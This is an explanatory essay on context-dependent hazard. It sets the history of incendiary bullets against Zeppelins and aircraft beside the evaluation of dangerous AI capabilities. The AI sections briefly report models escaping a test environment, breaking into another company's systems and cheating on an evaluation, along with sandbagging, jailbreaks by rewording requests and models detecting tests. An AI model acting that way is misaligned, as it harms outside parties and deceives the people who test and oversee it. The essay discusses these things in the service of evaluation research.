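# Context-dependent hazard: incendiary bullets, their targets, and the evaluation of dangerous AI capabilities

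## Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and how AI models are tested for danger

In 1916 British fighter pilots began to destroy hydrogen airships with explosive and incendiary bullets. But the same kind of bullet could start a lethal fire in an aeroplane only where it hit fuel or something else that would burn.

A context-dependent hazard like this one requires both a source of harm and a target that the source can harm. The idea now matters in practice to AI companies and governments, which test AI models for the ability to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They decide partly on the results whether to release a model and under what restrictions. But each test uses particular tools and a particular target, and the model is then used in other settings. People disagree about how far a result from one setting applies to another.

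### Hazard and risk

Disaster planners and cancer researchers distinguish the source of a harm from its likelihood. *Hazard*, an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Floods, venomous animals, factory explosions and chemical spills are all hazards. *Understanding disaster risk*, a page on the UN website PreventionWeb, defines exposure as the situation of people, buildings and other assets in a hazard-prone area, and vulnerability as the characteristics that make them more susceptible to damage. In other words, exposure is whether, and how often, the hazard reaches something it can harm, and vulnerability is how easily that thing is harmed.

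Risk, meaning how likely harm is and how bad it would be, depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability together. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines it as the loss that could occur in a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". Capacity here means the strengths and resources with which a community manages the danger, such as its fire brigade, not the capabilities of an AI model. PreventionWeb's *Hazard* leaves capacity out and gives the formula Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. The formula is rough, since these factors rarely come in units that can be multiplied, but it correctly implies that the risk is zero if any factor is zero. An earthquake under an empty desert is a violent hazard but poses hardly any disaster risk, because almost nothing is exposed to it.

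The risk from drain cleaner also depends on exposure and vulnerability, even when the liquid is equally caustic. In an invented example, the chance that somebody touches the liquid within a year is 1 in 10,000 if it is in a sealed bottle in a locked cupboard, and 1 in 10 if it is in an open bucket on the kitchen floor. If contact causes a serious burn half the time, the chance of a serious burn is 1 in 20,000 for the cupboard and 1 in 20 for the bucket. This thousandfold difference comes from exposure alone. If everyone in the kitchen wears gloves and goggles, so that contact causes a serious burn only one time in fifty, the figure for the bucket falls to 1 in 500 because vulnerability is lower.

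The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, distinguishes hazard from risk especially sharply. The introduction to IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025), a volume on two industrial chemicals, defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. The agency's reviews assess only hazards, and in 2019 it replaced the word "risks" with "hazards" in the title of the series. It will list an agent even where the risk looks low in some situations, because low-level exposure may be widespread and exposure levels in many populations are unknown. An earlier wording, in IARC's *Preamble* (2019), also gave the prospect of new uses as a reason, and it described a hazard as an agent that can cause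 cancer "under some circumstances". Calling something a hazard therefore implies that harmful circumstances exist somewhere, but a statement of risk has to specify the circumstances.

In this vocabulary, an incendiary bullet is the same hazard whatever it hits, but the risk changes with the target. "Context-dependent hazard" is therefore a loose term for a danger that arises from the combination of a hazard and what it meets. Applying "hazard" to ammunition is an analogy, because UNDRR excludes armed conflict from its definition. UNDRR also characterises each hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability, so its concept of a hazard includes some of the surroundings. The idea of a hazard that stays fixed while its surroundings vary fits the cancer agency's usage better than UNDRR's.

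### Models, agents and benchmark scores

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text until it can write, translate, summarise and usually produce computer code. These skills develop as training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, rather than being programmed by hand. Developers discover much of what the model can do by testing it after training.

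The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 was a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An AI agent is a system that can pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's command line. Scaffolding is the software that connects the model to these tools. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window may be able to explain how an attack on a network works, but with scaffolding and a connection to the network, it may be able to carry out the attack.

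A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. The score is often the percentage of tasks a system gets right. By late 2025, for example, leading models scored over 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Benchmarks become less useful over time. Once many models score near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and if the questions end up in the training data, scores rise without any gain in skill.

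A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something seriously harmful or help someone do it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early account of such tests. The capabilities it lists include attacking computer systems, deceiving and manipulating people, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems, and escaping from the computers on which the model runs. Testers may give a model a hacking exercise in which it must find a hidden piece of text. They may also run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only other resources, such as the internet.

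A dangerous-capability evaluation can take the form of a benchmark, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that a benchmark usually measures whether a model can complete a task, while a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. Testers therefore need to specify what that actor already had, which obstacle the model weakens and which obstacles remain. Developers don't always work this way. xAI, for example, set its risk thresholds by scores on public benchmarks, according to the survey of company policies by Bengio and colleagues.

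A model's capability is what it can do when someone directs it and gives it stated tools, time and access, while its propensity is what it tends to do in a given setting. A locksmith, for example, can open most front doors on a street but doesn't try to. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, from "alignment evaluations", which test whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Either capability or propensity can be worrying without the other. As CSIS notes, an obedient model may help a criminal who asks it to, and a disobedient one may lack the skill to do much damage.

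An incident in July 2026 showed both capability and propensity. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The models were capable of exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, but a test that measured only hacking skill would not have revealed in advance their propensity to use it on an outside company to get the answers.

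### How test results bear on the release of a model

Companies and governments base decisions about model releases partly on these tests. Companies usually do so through if-then commitments, which Bengio and colleagues describe. The company commits to take stated measures if an evaluation shows that a model has reached a stated capability, such as giving novices meaningful help with a chemical or biological weapon. The measures range from tighter security and monitoring to withholding the model or halting its development. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, most of them built on such commitments. That year several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments have since intervened directly. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN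 #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, and launched it publicly on July 9. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #79* (2026) that by mid-August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models and had decided not to publish it.

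Releasing a model changes exposure, in the sense used in the drain-cleaner example. Shevlane and colleagues describe deployment, or making a model available for use, as a large increase in the model's exposure to the outside world. They recommend that developers widen access gradually, as evidence of safety accumulates, and keep testing after release, because users will find applications and ways of prompting that nobody foresaw.

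Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Part of this gap comes from faults in the tests themselves, which would remain even if real-world conditions matched the test exactly. Many benchmarks fail to measure what their makers claim. A multiple-choice format, for instance, may let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. In experiments, models have also performed below their real ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

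Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to what happens with real users. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Because the study compares altered models with unaltered ones, it is good evidence that a benchmark can miss an important difference between two models, but weaker evidence that one model behaves differently in two settings.

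Researchers have warned that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every failure. Some got past models' safety training by rewording harmful requests, for example by putting them in the past tense. The models stayed the same and only the input changed. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a tester could copy the tools and targets of the real setting faithfully and still get a misleading result.

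### Two readings of a test result

Should people read a test result as a fact about the model, or about the model in a stated environment? Suppose an AI agent breaks into a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, with nobody defending it. On the first reading, the model can break into company networks and usually succeeds. The second reading supports only a narrower conclusion, that the agent broke into a network of this design seven times out of ten with these tools, this much time and no defenders. The issue is whether the success rate depends only on the model, written s(M), or also on the environment, written s(M, E). Here E covers the tools, permissions, targets and defences around the model, and the people and other agents it deals with.

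Hardly anyone would deny that E makes some difference. Bengio and colleagues include it in their glossary, which defines capabilities as what a person or an AI system can do "in specific conditions". In ordinary speech, people tend to leave out the conditions and say that a model "can hack" or "cannot hack". Whether that matters depends on how much s changes when E changes. If s barely changes, one careful test is enough for every setting, and leaving E out does no harm. If s changes a lot, the seven successes may exaggerate the danger of an agent that will face alert defenders, and a low score may understate the danger of a model that gets better tools a month after the test. This is a question about how to read evidence, and one can make progress on it without first settling whether danger is a property of the model.

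The answer may also differ for successes and failures. Seven successful break-ins show that the agent can break in under at least one set of circumstances, which is all that a claim about a hazard, in the cancer agency's sense, requires. Ten failures would not show that no such circumstances exist. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and look for weaknesses. A red team that finds no risk has not shown that the risk is low, and its findings can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has.

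## Why incendiary bullets could destroy hydrogen airships

For most of the first two years of the First World War, the bullets that British pilots fired at German airships did hardly any harm, mainly because of how the airships held their gas. *Defeating the Zeppelins*, a talk at the UK National Archives (Castle, 2016), describes a Zeppelin as a light, fabric-covered metal frame with up to 19 separate bags of hydrogen hung inside it and compartments for the crew and engines underneath. Together the bags held up to 2 million cubic feet of hydrogen (about 57,000 cubic metres), which lifted the ship because hydrogen is far lighter than air.

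Bullet holes let hydrogen out of an airship slowly, because the gas in its bags was at almost the same pressure as the air outside. A toy balloon bursts when pricked because its stretched rubber squeezes the gas inside, but an airship's bags did not squeeze their gas. Even at the top of a bag 20 metres high, the pressure difference was only about 0.2% of atmospheric pressure. On a rough calculation, a hole as wide as a rifle bullet, halfway up such a bag, would leak about five cubic metres of hydrogen an hour. With a hundred such holes, the ship would lose about 1% of its gas in an hour, and the crew included a sailmaker who sealed holes with glue. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer, tested this for a television documentary by shooting at bags of hydrogen. The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Attack of the Zeppelins* reports that each shot left a small hole and that a few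 such holes "barely made any difference".

The British knew this when they gave their night pilots the Lewis gun, a light machine gun fed from a drum that held 47 rounds at first and later about twice as many. Jones (1931) writes in *The War in the Air*, the British official history, that nobody at first thought of destroying an airship with it. They hoped that three or four drums would puncture the gas bags badly enough to bring the ship down in the sea on its way home.

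### Why pure hydrogen does not burn

Hydrogen catches fire easily when mixed with air. According to H2Tools, a hydrogen-safety website, the mixture can burn when it is 4% to 75% hydrogen by volume. For petrol vapour, the range is only 1.4% to 7.6%. Hydrogen also takes less energy to ignite, usually given as about 0.02 millijoules at the most favourable mixture, compared with about 0.2 for petrol vapour. A static spark too weak to ignite petrol vapour can therefore ignite hydrogen.

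But fire needs a fuel, an oxidant such as air, and a source of ignition, as the US Department of Energy's *Safe Use of Hydrogen* explains. A full gas bag contained plenty of fuel but almost no air. Its hydrogen concentration was far above the 75% limit, so a burning bullet could pass through the middle of the bag without lighting anything there. *Hydrogen hazards and safety*, an entry in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, says a mixture needs more than about 5% oxygen to burn. This is the same limit, because a mixture of 75% hydrogen is 25% air, and about a fifth of air is oxygen.

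A small leak may not burn either. Hydrogen rises and spreads so quickly that the leaked gas can mix with air and stay below the lower limit, according to NREL, a US government energy laboratory. A flammable mixture forms between these extremes, so an attacker had to open a bag widely enough for that mixture to collect and ignite it. The fire could then spread by burning away the fabric around the hole and exposing more hydrogen to the air.

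German crews also took precautions against igniting escaping hydrogen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Scourge of the Zeppelins* (2012) describes a gunner on a platform on top of the hull who could not fire without orders, because a burst from the gun would be disastrous if the ship was releasing hydrogen.

### The inert-gas belief

*The Nocturnal Defense of Great Britain in the First World War* (Johnson, 1998) describes an early incendiary bullet that pilots fired from obsolete single-shot carbines. The bullet could not pierce an airship's fabric at combat range. British officials instead became convinced that it failed because Zeppelins had a double hull, with engine exhaust between the layers to smother any fire.

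On 22 May 1916 Christopher Addison, a junior minister at the Ministry of Munitions, answered an MP who wanted an official description of a Zeppelin's vulnerable parts for inventors to use. According to Hansard (1916), the parliamentary record, Addison replied that the ministry did not know enough to give one, and that the difficulty of setting airships alight might be due, in some cases, to "an envelope of inert gases surrounding the hydrogen containers". When the MP asked again in August, Hansard records that the government said publishing such technical information would probably not help, which left inventors outside government to design bullets without an official description of the target.

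The inert gas did not exist. Jones calls the belief that it did "erroneous, but firmly held by some of those in authority", and writes that it encouraged faith in bombs and held back the development of explosive and incendiary bullets.

By the time Addison spoke, the British had burned a Zeppelin in the air. On the night of 6–7 June 1915 Flight Sub-Lieutenant Rex Warneford climbed above LZ 37 over Belgium and dropped six bombs on it, and it burst into flames. This showed that a Zeppelin was not fireproof, but it did not show why bullets failed. The obstacle could have been a layer of inert gas or a lack of air, and a bomb that tore the hull open would overcome either one by scattering the inert gas and letting in air. If inert gas was the obstacle, it made sense to try a bigger weapon, which in practice meant bombs. If the obstacle was lack of air, a bullet that made a larger hole might be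 enough.

A pilot had to get above an airship to bomb it, and pilots seldom could. The standard home-defence aeroplane, the BE2c, took about 50 minutes to reach 10,000 feet, and an airship could easily outclimb it. Warneford was lucky because, as Johnson explains, he was already high up, on his way to bomb an airship shed, when he saw LZ 37 still climbing over friendly territory. Johnson adds that whenever bombs destroyed a Zeppelin, the pilot had an unusual advantage in height.

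It is hard to say how long the belief delayed the adoption of these bullets. The engineer John Pomeroy submitted a prototype explosive bullet to the War Office in August 1914, and the authorities approved the finished version only in August 1916, after good results in trials that July. But some of the delay had technical causes, since early production bullets tended to explode too soon. Jones records that even the approved bullet would not explode against fabric containing rubber, and engineers had to make a more sensitive version.

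### Why pilots mixed their ammunition

By the summer of 1916 pilots had three new bullets, each named after its inventor. The Pomeroy was explosive, the Buckingham was incendiary, and the Brock was both. Castle writes that none seemed completely effective alone, but that they showed great promise together. In theory, an explosive bullet would blow a hole in a gas bag so that hydrogen escaped and mixed with air, and a later incendiary bullet would light the mixture. Ground crews therefore loaded different types into the same drum.

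The new ammunition had an unpromising start in late April 1916, when two pilots attacked the army Zeppelin LZ 97. *Spirit of North Weald* (2024), a local history booklet from Epping Forest District Council, records that Captain Arthur Harris had the newly issued incendiary rounds but his gun jammed repeatedly. Lieutenant William Leefe Robinson's gun jammed five times and fired only about 20 rounds, according to Hale's RAF Museum article *Destruction of a "baby killer"* (2016). The attack failed, but the pilots fired too few rounds to test the bullets properly. After encouraging trials in July, the pilots of the Royal Flying Corps, the army's air service, stopped carrying bombs.

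### SL 11, drum by drum

On the afternoon of 2 September 1916, sixteen airships set out to bomb London in the largest airship raid of the war. Robinson took off from Suttons Farm, east of the city, shortly after 11 p.m. According to his report, which Jones reprints, he took 53 minutes to climb to 10,000 feet. At 1.10 a.m. he saw an airship in the searchlights. He followed it for about ten minutes, keeping his height rather than gaining speed, but lost it in cloud. Nearly an hour later, searchlights picked up another airship over north London. This time he put the nose down and flew straight at it.

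Robinson flew along beneath the airship from bow to stern, about 800 feet below it, and spread the bullets from his first drum along the hull. The drum held alternating Brock and Pomeroy bullets, and they seemed to have no effect. He moved to one side and fired a second drum along the flank, again without result. Then he got behind the airship, 500 feet or less below it, and fired all of a third drum into one place under the tail. "I hardly finished the drum before I saw the part fired at glow," he wrote. Within seconds the whole rear of the ship was blazing. It fell at the village of Cuffley, and all 16 crew members died.

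The airship was SL 11, though people at the time called every German airship a Zeppelin. Its maker was a rival firm, Schütte-Lanz, which built its frames of wood and plywood. The wood burned for nearly two hours on the ground and left little wreckage. The wooden frame does not explain why the airship caught fire, though, because the metal-framed Zeppelins that British pilots shot down over the next three months also burned.

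The simplest explanation for the third drum's success is that Robinson concentrated his fire. Many bullets in one place would open a large hole, let gas and air mix there, and ignite the mixture. But he also fired the third drum from closer range, and hydrogen may have been leaking into the space under the cover for several minutes through holes made by the first two.

Three weeks later Second Lieutenant Frederick Sowrey destroyed the Zeppelin L 32, also with his third drum. Castle says that Sowrey concentrated that drum on one area, but Sowrey wrote in his own report, which Jones prints, "All firing was traversing fire along the envelope", meaning that he swept fire from all three drums along the hull. Sowrey's account deserves more weight because he fired the gun and wrote the report within days. If it is right, concentrated fire was not essential, and the gas that had already escaped may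 have mattered as much as the aim.

The table gives details of six attacks from the accounts by Jones and Castle.

| Night in 1916 | Airship | What the pilot fired | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 September | SL 11 | Two drums along the hull, a third at one spot | Burned |
| 23–24 September | L 32 | Three drums, all along the hull | Burned |
| 23–24 September | L 33 | One drum of mixed ammunition, then a jam | No fire |
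| 23–24 September | Unidentified, near Lowestoft | One drum of explosive ammunition | No fire |
| 1–2 October | L 31 | Several bursts at close range | Burned |
| 27–28 November | L 34 | 71 rounds, aimed at one part of the hull | Burned |

These six cases are too few to give a success rate, and Jones mentions many other unsuccessful attacks. The pilots also did not know how many of their bullets had hit. Still, the table shows that a hit with the right ammunition was far from certain to start a fire. SL 11 and L 32 each survived two drums, and the two airships that did not burn had each been fired on with only about one.

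An incendiary bullet's chance of starting a fatal fire depended on the state of the target when it hit as well as on the bullet. The chance was higher once other bullets had let gas out into the air, which is why pilots mixed their ammunition. If every hit instead had the same chance *p* of starting a fatal fire, regardless of earlier hits, the chance of a fire after *n* hits would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a hundred hits would give a 63% chance, and an airship that had survived two drums would be no easier to burn with the third.

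### Credit for the bullets

The inventors and their supporters disagreed about whose bullet deserved the credit. Pomeroy received £25,000 for his. Frank Brock, a naval officer, died in the raid on Zeebrugge in April 1918. The Cambridge engineering department's article credits the incendiary bullets of Jim Buckingham, Hunt's great-uncle. But Robinson mentioned only Brock and Pomeroy bullets. Sowrey listed Brock, Pomeroy and "Tracer", a bullet that leaves a visible trail. The tracer may have been Buckingham's bullet, which left a trail of smoke.

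Nobody could have recovered the decisive bullet from a burnt-out airship. If one bullet punctured a gas bag and another lit the escaping hydrogen, the fire needed both, and there is no sensible way to say how much each contributed.

### How far the ammunition explains the end of the raids

British pilots shot down no airships over Britain before September 1916, then burned five in three months: SL 11, L 32, L 31, L 34 and L 21. The new bullets are the most obvious difference. Better aeroplanes cannot explain the change, because the army had stationed BE2cs around London since the end of 1915, and Robinson and Sowrey were both flying that type.

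Searchlights, guns and a telephone warning system had also improved during the year, and a pilot had to find an airship before he could burn it. The last two flights of L 31 over the London area show how much this mattered. On 23–24 September its commander, Heinrich Mathy, bombed London and got away. Pilots with the new ammunition were in the air, but mist in the Lea valley had put the searchlights out of action, and Jones thinks this probably saved him. A week later the night was clear enough for the searchlights to hold L 31, and Second Lieutenant Wulstan Tempest saw it from about 15 miles away and shot it down in flames. In disaster planners' terms, the hazard and the airship's vulnerability were much the same on both nights, but its exposure differed.

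Guns on the ground could also bring down an airship without setting it alight. In the spring of 1916, anti-aircraft fire damaged L 15, which came down in the sea off Margate. On the night L 32 burned, shells holed several of L 33's gas bags. Second Lieutenant Alfred Brandon then fired into L 33 without igniting it, but it lost so much gas that it had to land in an Essex field. It caught fire there (Castle says the crew lit it), but the flames hardly damaged the frame because so little hydrogen remained.

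After the loss of SL 11 the German army sent no more airships against Britain. The navy continued, but less often. Castle counts 22 airship raids in 1916, six in 1917 and three in 1918. The bullets indirectly caused part of this decline. To stay out of reach, the navy introduced Zeppelins that normally flew at about 16,500 feet, where the crews suffered from cold and lack of oxygen and the winds were dangerous. In October 1917 a gale scattered eleven airships and, by Castle's count, led to the loss of four. By then Germany also had long-range bomber aeroplanes that could do more damage. The ammunition is the best single explanation for the losses of late 1916, but it explains less of the decline over the next two years.

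### The same bullets against helium

Filling the airships with helium would have protected them from the same British bullets. Helium is also much lighter than air, but it does not burn in any mixture. An explosive bullet would still have torn the fabric of a helium bag, but the incendiary bullet after it could not have ignited the escaping gas. The pilot would again have been limited to making leaks, perhaps larger than before, and hoping that the ship came down in the sea.

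An airship filled with helium could still have caught fire, because the engines ran on petrol and Schütte-Lanz ships had wooden frames. Johnson even suggests that the varnish on the outer cover was probably a bigger fire hazard than the gas inside the hull. Helium is also heavier than hydrogen and lifts about 7% less for the same volume. The frame, engines and crew would have weighed as much as before, so the airship would have had to make up all the lost lift by carrying less fuel and fewer bombs.

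Germany had to use hydrogen in its airships because it could not get enough helium. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that the world's helium supply at the time would not have filled one airship. Nearly all the reserves lay under the Great Plains of the United States, which did not want to sell a strategic material to Germany. Twenty years later the United States still refused, so the passenger airship *Hindenburg* flew with hydrogen. A spark of unknown origin ignited the gas as the ship was landing in New Jersey in May 1937.

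## The same kind of ammunition fired at aeroplanes

Incendiary bullets could set fire to an aeroplane's fuel, but the fuel tanks made up a much smaller part of the target than the hydrogen did in an airship. A bullet that went through a wing or tail usually met nothing that would keep burning, especially once aeroplanes were built of metal. The common claim that incendiary bullets worked only against hydrogen and were harmless to ordinary aircraft is therefore true of most of an aeroplane's structure but not of its fuel tanks.

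The bullets changed fairly little between the wars. *.303 inch Incendiary*, a reference page on British cartridges, describes several versions of the phosphorus-filled Buckingham bullet. One from 1917 had a flat nose, 4 mm across, to punch a cleaner hole in balloon fabric. The version approved in 1928 had a step around the bullet for the same purpose, and British fighters still carried it in 1940, when they were shooting at metal bombers.

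### Aeroplane fires in the First World War

In principle, most aeroplanes of 1914 to 1918 could burn almost entirely. They had wooden frames and fabric skins painted with dope, a flammable lacquer that tightened the cloth. They also carried petrol, usually in tanks with no protection against bullets.

The weapons historian Anthony Williams, in a talk on the RAF Museum's website, says that the British initially kept explosive and incendiary bullets for home defence, because airships were the urgent target and there were doubts about whether the bullets were legal. British pilots therefore had little chance at first to find out what the new ammunition would do to an aeroplane, and a shortage of burnt aeroplanes in 1916 would be poor evidence that the bullets could not burn them. Both sides used such bullets later in the war.

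German designers made different incendiary bullets for different targets. According to an extract from Anders Jonsson's book *WW1 Aircraft Performance* on the Wings of War forum, one type was already burning when it reached its target, which suited it to balloons. A second type had a steel core for penetration and phosphorus for starting fires. Its name, *Flugzeugbrand mit Stahlkern*, means "aircraft fire with steel core", and its development implies that aeroplanes could also be set on fire.

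The best figures are for the DH-4, a two-seat bomber that American airmen nicknamed the "Flaming Coffin". The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *De Havilland DH-4* reports that eight of the 33 DH-4s the United States lost in combat, about a quarter, burned as they fell. An archived history page, also called *De Havilland DH-4*, adds that this share was no greater than for the French and British aeroplanes in American service. The nickname wrongly singled out the DH-4, since aeroplanes of any make often burned when they were shot down.

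The figure is less useful for judging incendiary bullets because it counts aeroplanes that were lost rather than aeroplanes that were hit, and an ordinary bullet could also start a fire by letting petrol leak onto a hot engine. The DH-4's pressurised tank also tended to explode, and a rubber fuel line ran under its exhaust manifold. The count doesn't separate fires that began in the fuel from fires that began in the doped fabric. It is plausible but unproven that a bullet was harmless to these wooden aeroplanes unless it hit the petrol.

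### Hurricanes and bombers in 1940

The Battle of Britain, the German air campaign against Britain in the summer and autumn of 1940, provides much clearer evidence. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who commanded the British fighters, described their equipment in an appendix to his despatch on the battle, published in The London Gazette (1946). Engineers had covered the Hurricane fighter's wing tanks with Linatex, a material that sealed bullet holes fairly well. They left the reserve tank in the fuselage bare because it was hard to reach and they expected the aircraft's armour to shield it.

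Dowding wrote that incendiary bullets and cannon shells then set "a great number of Hurricanes" on fire. Flames filled the cockpits and badly burned the pilots before they could get out. Engineers covered the reserve tanks with Linatex as a top priority and put a metal bulkhead in front of the pilot to keep flames out. Dowding did not say how many Hurricanes burned or separate fires caused by bullets from those caused by shells, but his account shows that incendiary ammunition was dangerous to aeroplanes.

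He was much less enthusiastic about using it to attack bombers. British .303-inch bullets had set bombers' fuel tanks on fire, he wrote in the same despatch in The London Gazette, but the fuel often quenched a small bullet before it could take effect. The tanks were also such a small part of a bomber that pilots could not make them "the sole objective of attack". He favoured a larger gun loaded only partly with incendiary rounds.

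Williams's figures support both halves of this view. In firing tests, a new British incendiary bullet, the B Mark VI, set fuel tanks alight 20% of the time, twice as often as the Buckingham or its German equivalent. But if the tanks made up 5% of the area an attacker could hit, only one in a hundred of the new bullets that hit the aircraft would start a fire. In June 1940 the RAF was short of the new bullet and loaded it in one of a fighter's eight guns. Two of the others fired Buckinghams, two armour-piercing bullets and three ordinary ones. By 1942 the usual load was half incendiary and half armour-piercing.

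Explosive ammunition had helped burn the airships, but it also did limited damage to aeroplanes. In British tests, a 20 mm shell that burst on an aeroplane's surface normally blew a hole about six inches across and did no damage further away. Dowding called the effect "almost negligible". If there was no fuel behind the metal skin, there was nothing for the shell to ignite.

### The chance that one hit destroys an aeroplane

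In *Effectiveness of Incendiary Ammunition Against Aircraft Fuel Tanks* (1948), Arthur Stein and Mary Gene Torsch of the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories calculated the kill probability given a hit, which is the chance that a target is destroyed once a projectile has struck it. They counted an aircraft as destroyed if it would fall within five minutes. For a fuel fire to do this, five things have to happen in turn. Each probability in the table comes from their worked example and assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

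| Step | Probability | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The bullet strikes the area covered by the tank | 0.05 | The target: the tank's share of the aircraft, seen from the attacker's direction |
| It perforates the tank | 0.90 | Both: the bullet's speed, and the metal in front of the tank |
| It functions, meaning that its incendiary filling ignites | 0.80 | Both: the bullet's sensitivity, and the thickness of the aircraft's skin |
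| The fuel catches fire | 0.20 | Both: the bullet's flash, the fuel, the tank and the flow of air |
| The fire brings the aircraft down | 0.50 | Mainly the target: where the tank is, how much fuel feeds the fire, and any extinguishers |

Multiplying the five gives 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.0036, or about one chance in 280 for each random hit. For *n* hits, Stein and Torsch used 1 − e^(−*np*), where *p* is the chance for one hit. When *p* is small, this nearly equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula for independent hits. Twenty hits give a probability of about 0.07.

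If nearly the whole target held fuel, so that the first probability was 0.90 and everything else stayed the same, the chance of destruction would rise to about 0.065 per hit and, by the same formula, to about 0.73 for 20 hits. With the same bullet, an even chance of destruction would take about 190 hits on the ordinary aeroplane but 11 on the target full of fuel.

A better bullet cannot make up this difference. A bullet that always perforated the tank, functioned and lit the fuel would still have only a 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 chance of success per hit against the original aeroplane, or about 0.39 for 20 hits. The mediocre bullet would do better against the target full of fuel.

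These figures illustrate the effect of the target's layout. They do not estimate the chance of burning an airship, because the other four probabilities would also differ. For example, a bullet that needs a metal skin to set it off might pass through fabric without igniting, but a hydrogen fire was more likely to be fatal once it had taken hold.

Each of the five probabilities depends on more than the bullet. The third comes closest to depending on the bullet alone, but the target still affects it because the impact ignited these bullets. In preliminary tests against sheets of aluminium alloy, Stein and Torsch found that some rounds flashed at the sheet and others more than ten feet behind it. An observer estimated that one went off 35 feet behind. A round that ignites so late has already left the tank. Manufacturers could adjust a bullet's sensitivity so that it ignited closer to the skin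 of a particular target, but they had to know which target it would hit.

The fourth step is hard because liquid petrol, like the hydrogen inside a gas bag, has no air mixed into it. Stein and Torsch explain that a bullet entering below the fuel's surface cannot start a fatal fire inside the tank. The fire usually begins outside, where fuel sprays back through the hole and mixes with air. In their film of a bullet entering a water-filled tank, shot at about 4,000 frames a second, the spray appeared about 7 milliseconds after impact. A flash had to last longer than that to light fuel spray, and some lasted only about 2 milliseconds.

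Explosives alone could also fail for lack of air. When experimenters set off a pound of TNT in the middle of a full petrol tank, the explosion destroyed the tank but caused no fire.

The bullet still made a large difference at this step. A colleague, H. K. Weiss, fitted a formula to the results for petrol tanks in the wings of the P-38, an American fighter. It gives a fire in about 80% of penetrations by a 0.60-inch incendiary round striking at 2,100 feet per second. If the fourth probability in the worked example were 0.80 instead of 0.20, the chance of a kill would rise fourfold, to 0.0144 per hit, though the size of the tank would still limit it.

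### Hits on a leaking tank

The calculation for 20 hits assumes that they are independent, so the last is as likely to succeed as the first. This assumption fails if fuel leaks, as it did for concentrated fire on one part of an airship. An earlier bullet may fail to light the fuel but cause it to leak into the wing, where it mixes with air and is easier for a later bullet to light.

Stein and Torsch therefore calculated the chance of these fires separately. For each tank, they worked out the chance that *n* hits on the aircraft would include one hit on that tank, two hits, and so on. They then calculated the chance that one of those hits would start a fire because of an earlier leak, and added up the results. Order matters for this kind of damage because an incendiary flash that dies out before the leak begins cannot start a fire, whereas a twin-engined aeroplane can lose its engines in either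 order with the same result.

An invented example shows when this matters. Suppose a hit on an intact tank has a 1% chance of starting a fire and a 30% chance of causing a leak without a fire, and a leak raises the chance that the next hit starts a fire by 20 percentage points. If we ignore leaks, two hits would start a fire about 2% of the time. Including leaks raises this to 8%, four times as high. If a hit on an intact tank has a 20% chance of starting a fire instead of 1%, including leaks raises the result only from 36% to 42%.

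The calculations for a real bomber, the B-25, followed the same pattern. Stein and Torsch report that earlier leaks made an appreciable difference only where a single shot was extremely unlikely to succeed. They concluded that several passes at an aeroplane should be about as effective as one long burst with the same number of hits. This need not hold for hydrogen airships if a single bullet was very unlikely to light an intact gas bag.

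### Self-sealing tanks

Air forces could also lower the chance of a fire by changing the target. *Won't Catch Fire*, a newspaper report of April 1939, describes a new British petrol tank with a spongy, rubber-like covering nearly an inch thick. When a bullet went through, the covering closed and sealed the hole. According to the report, warplanes with these tanks would not catch fire even when riddled with machine-gun bullets.

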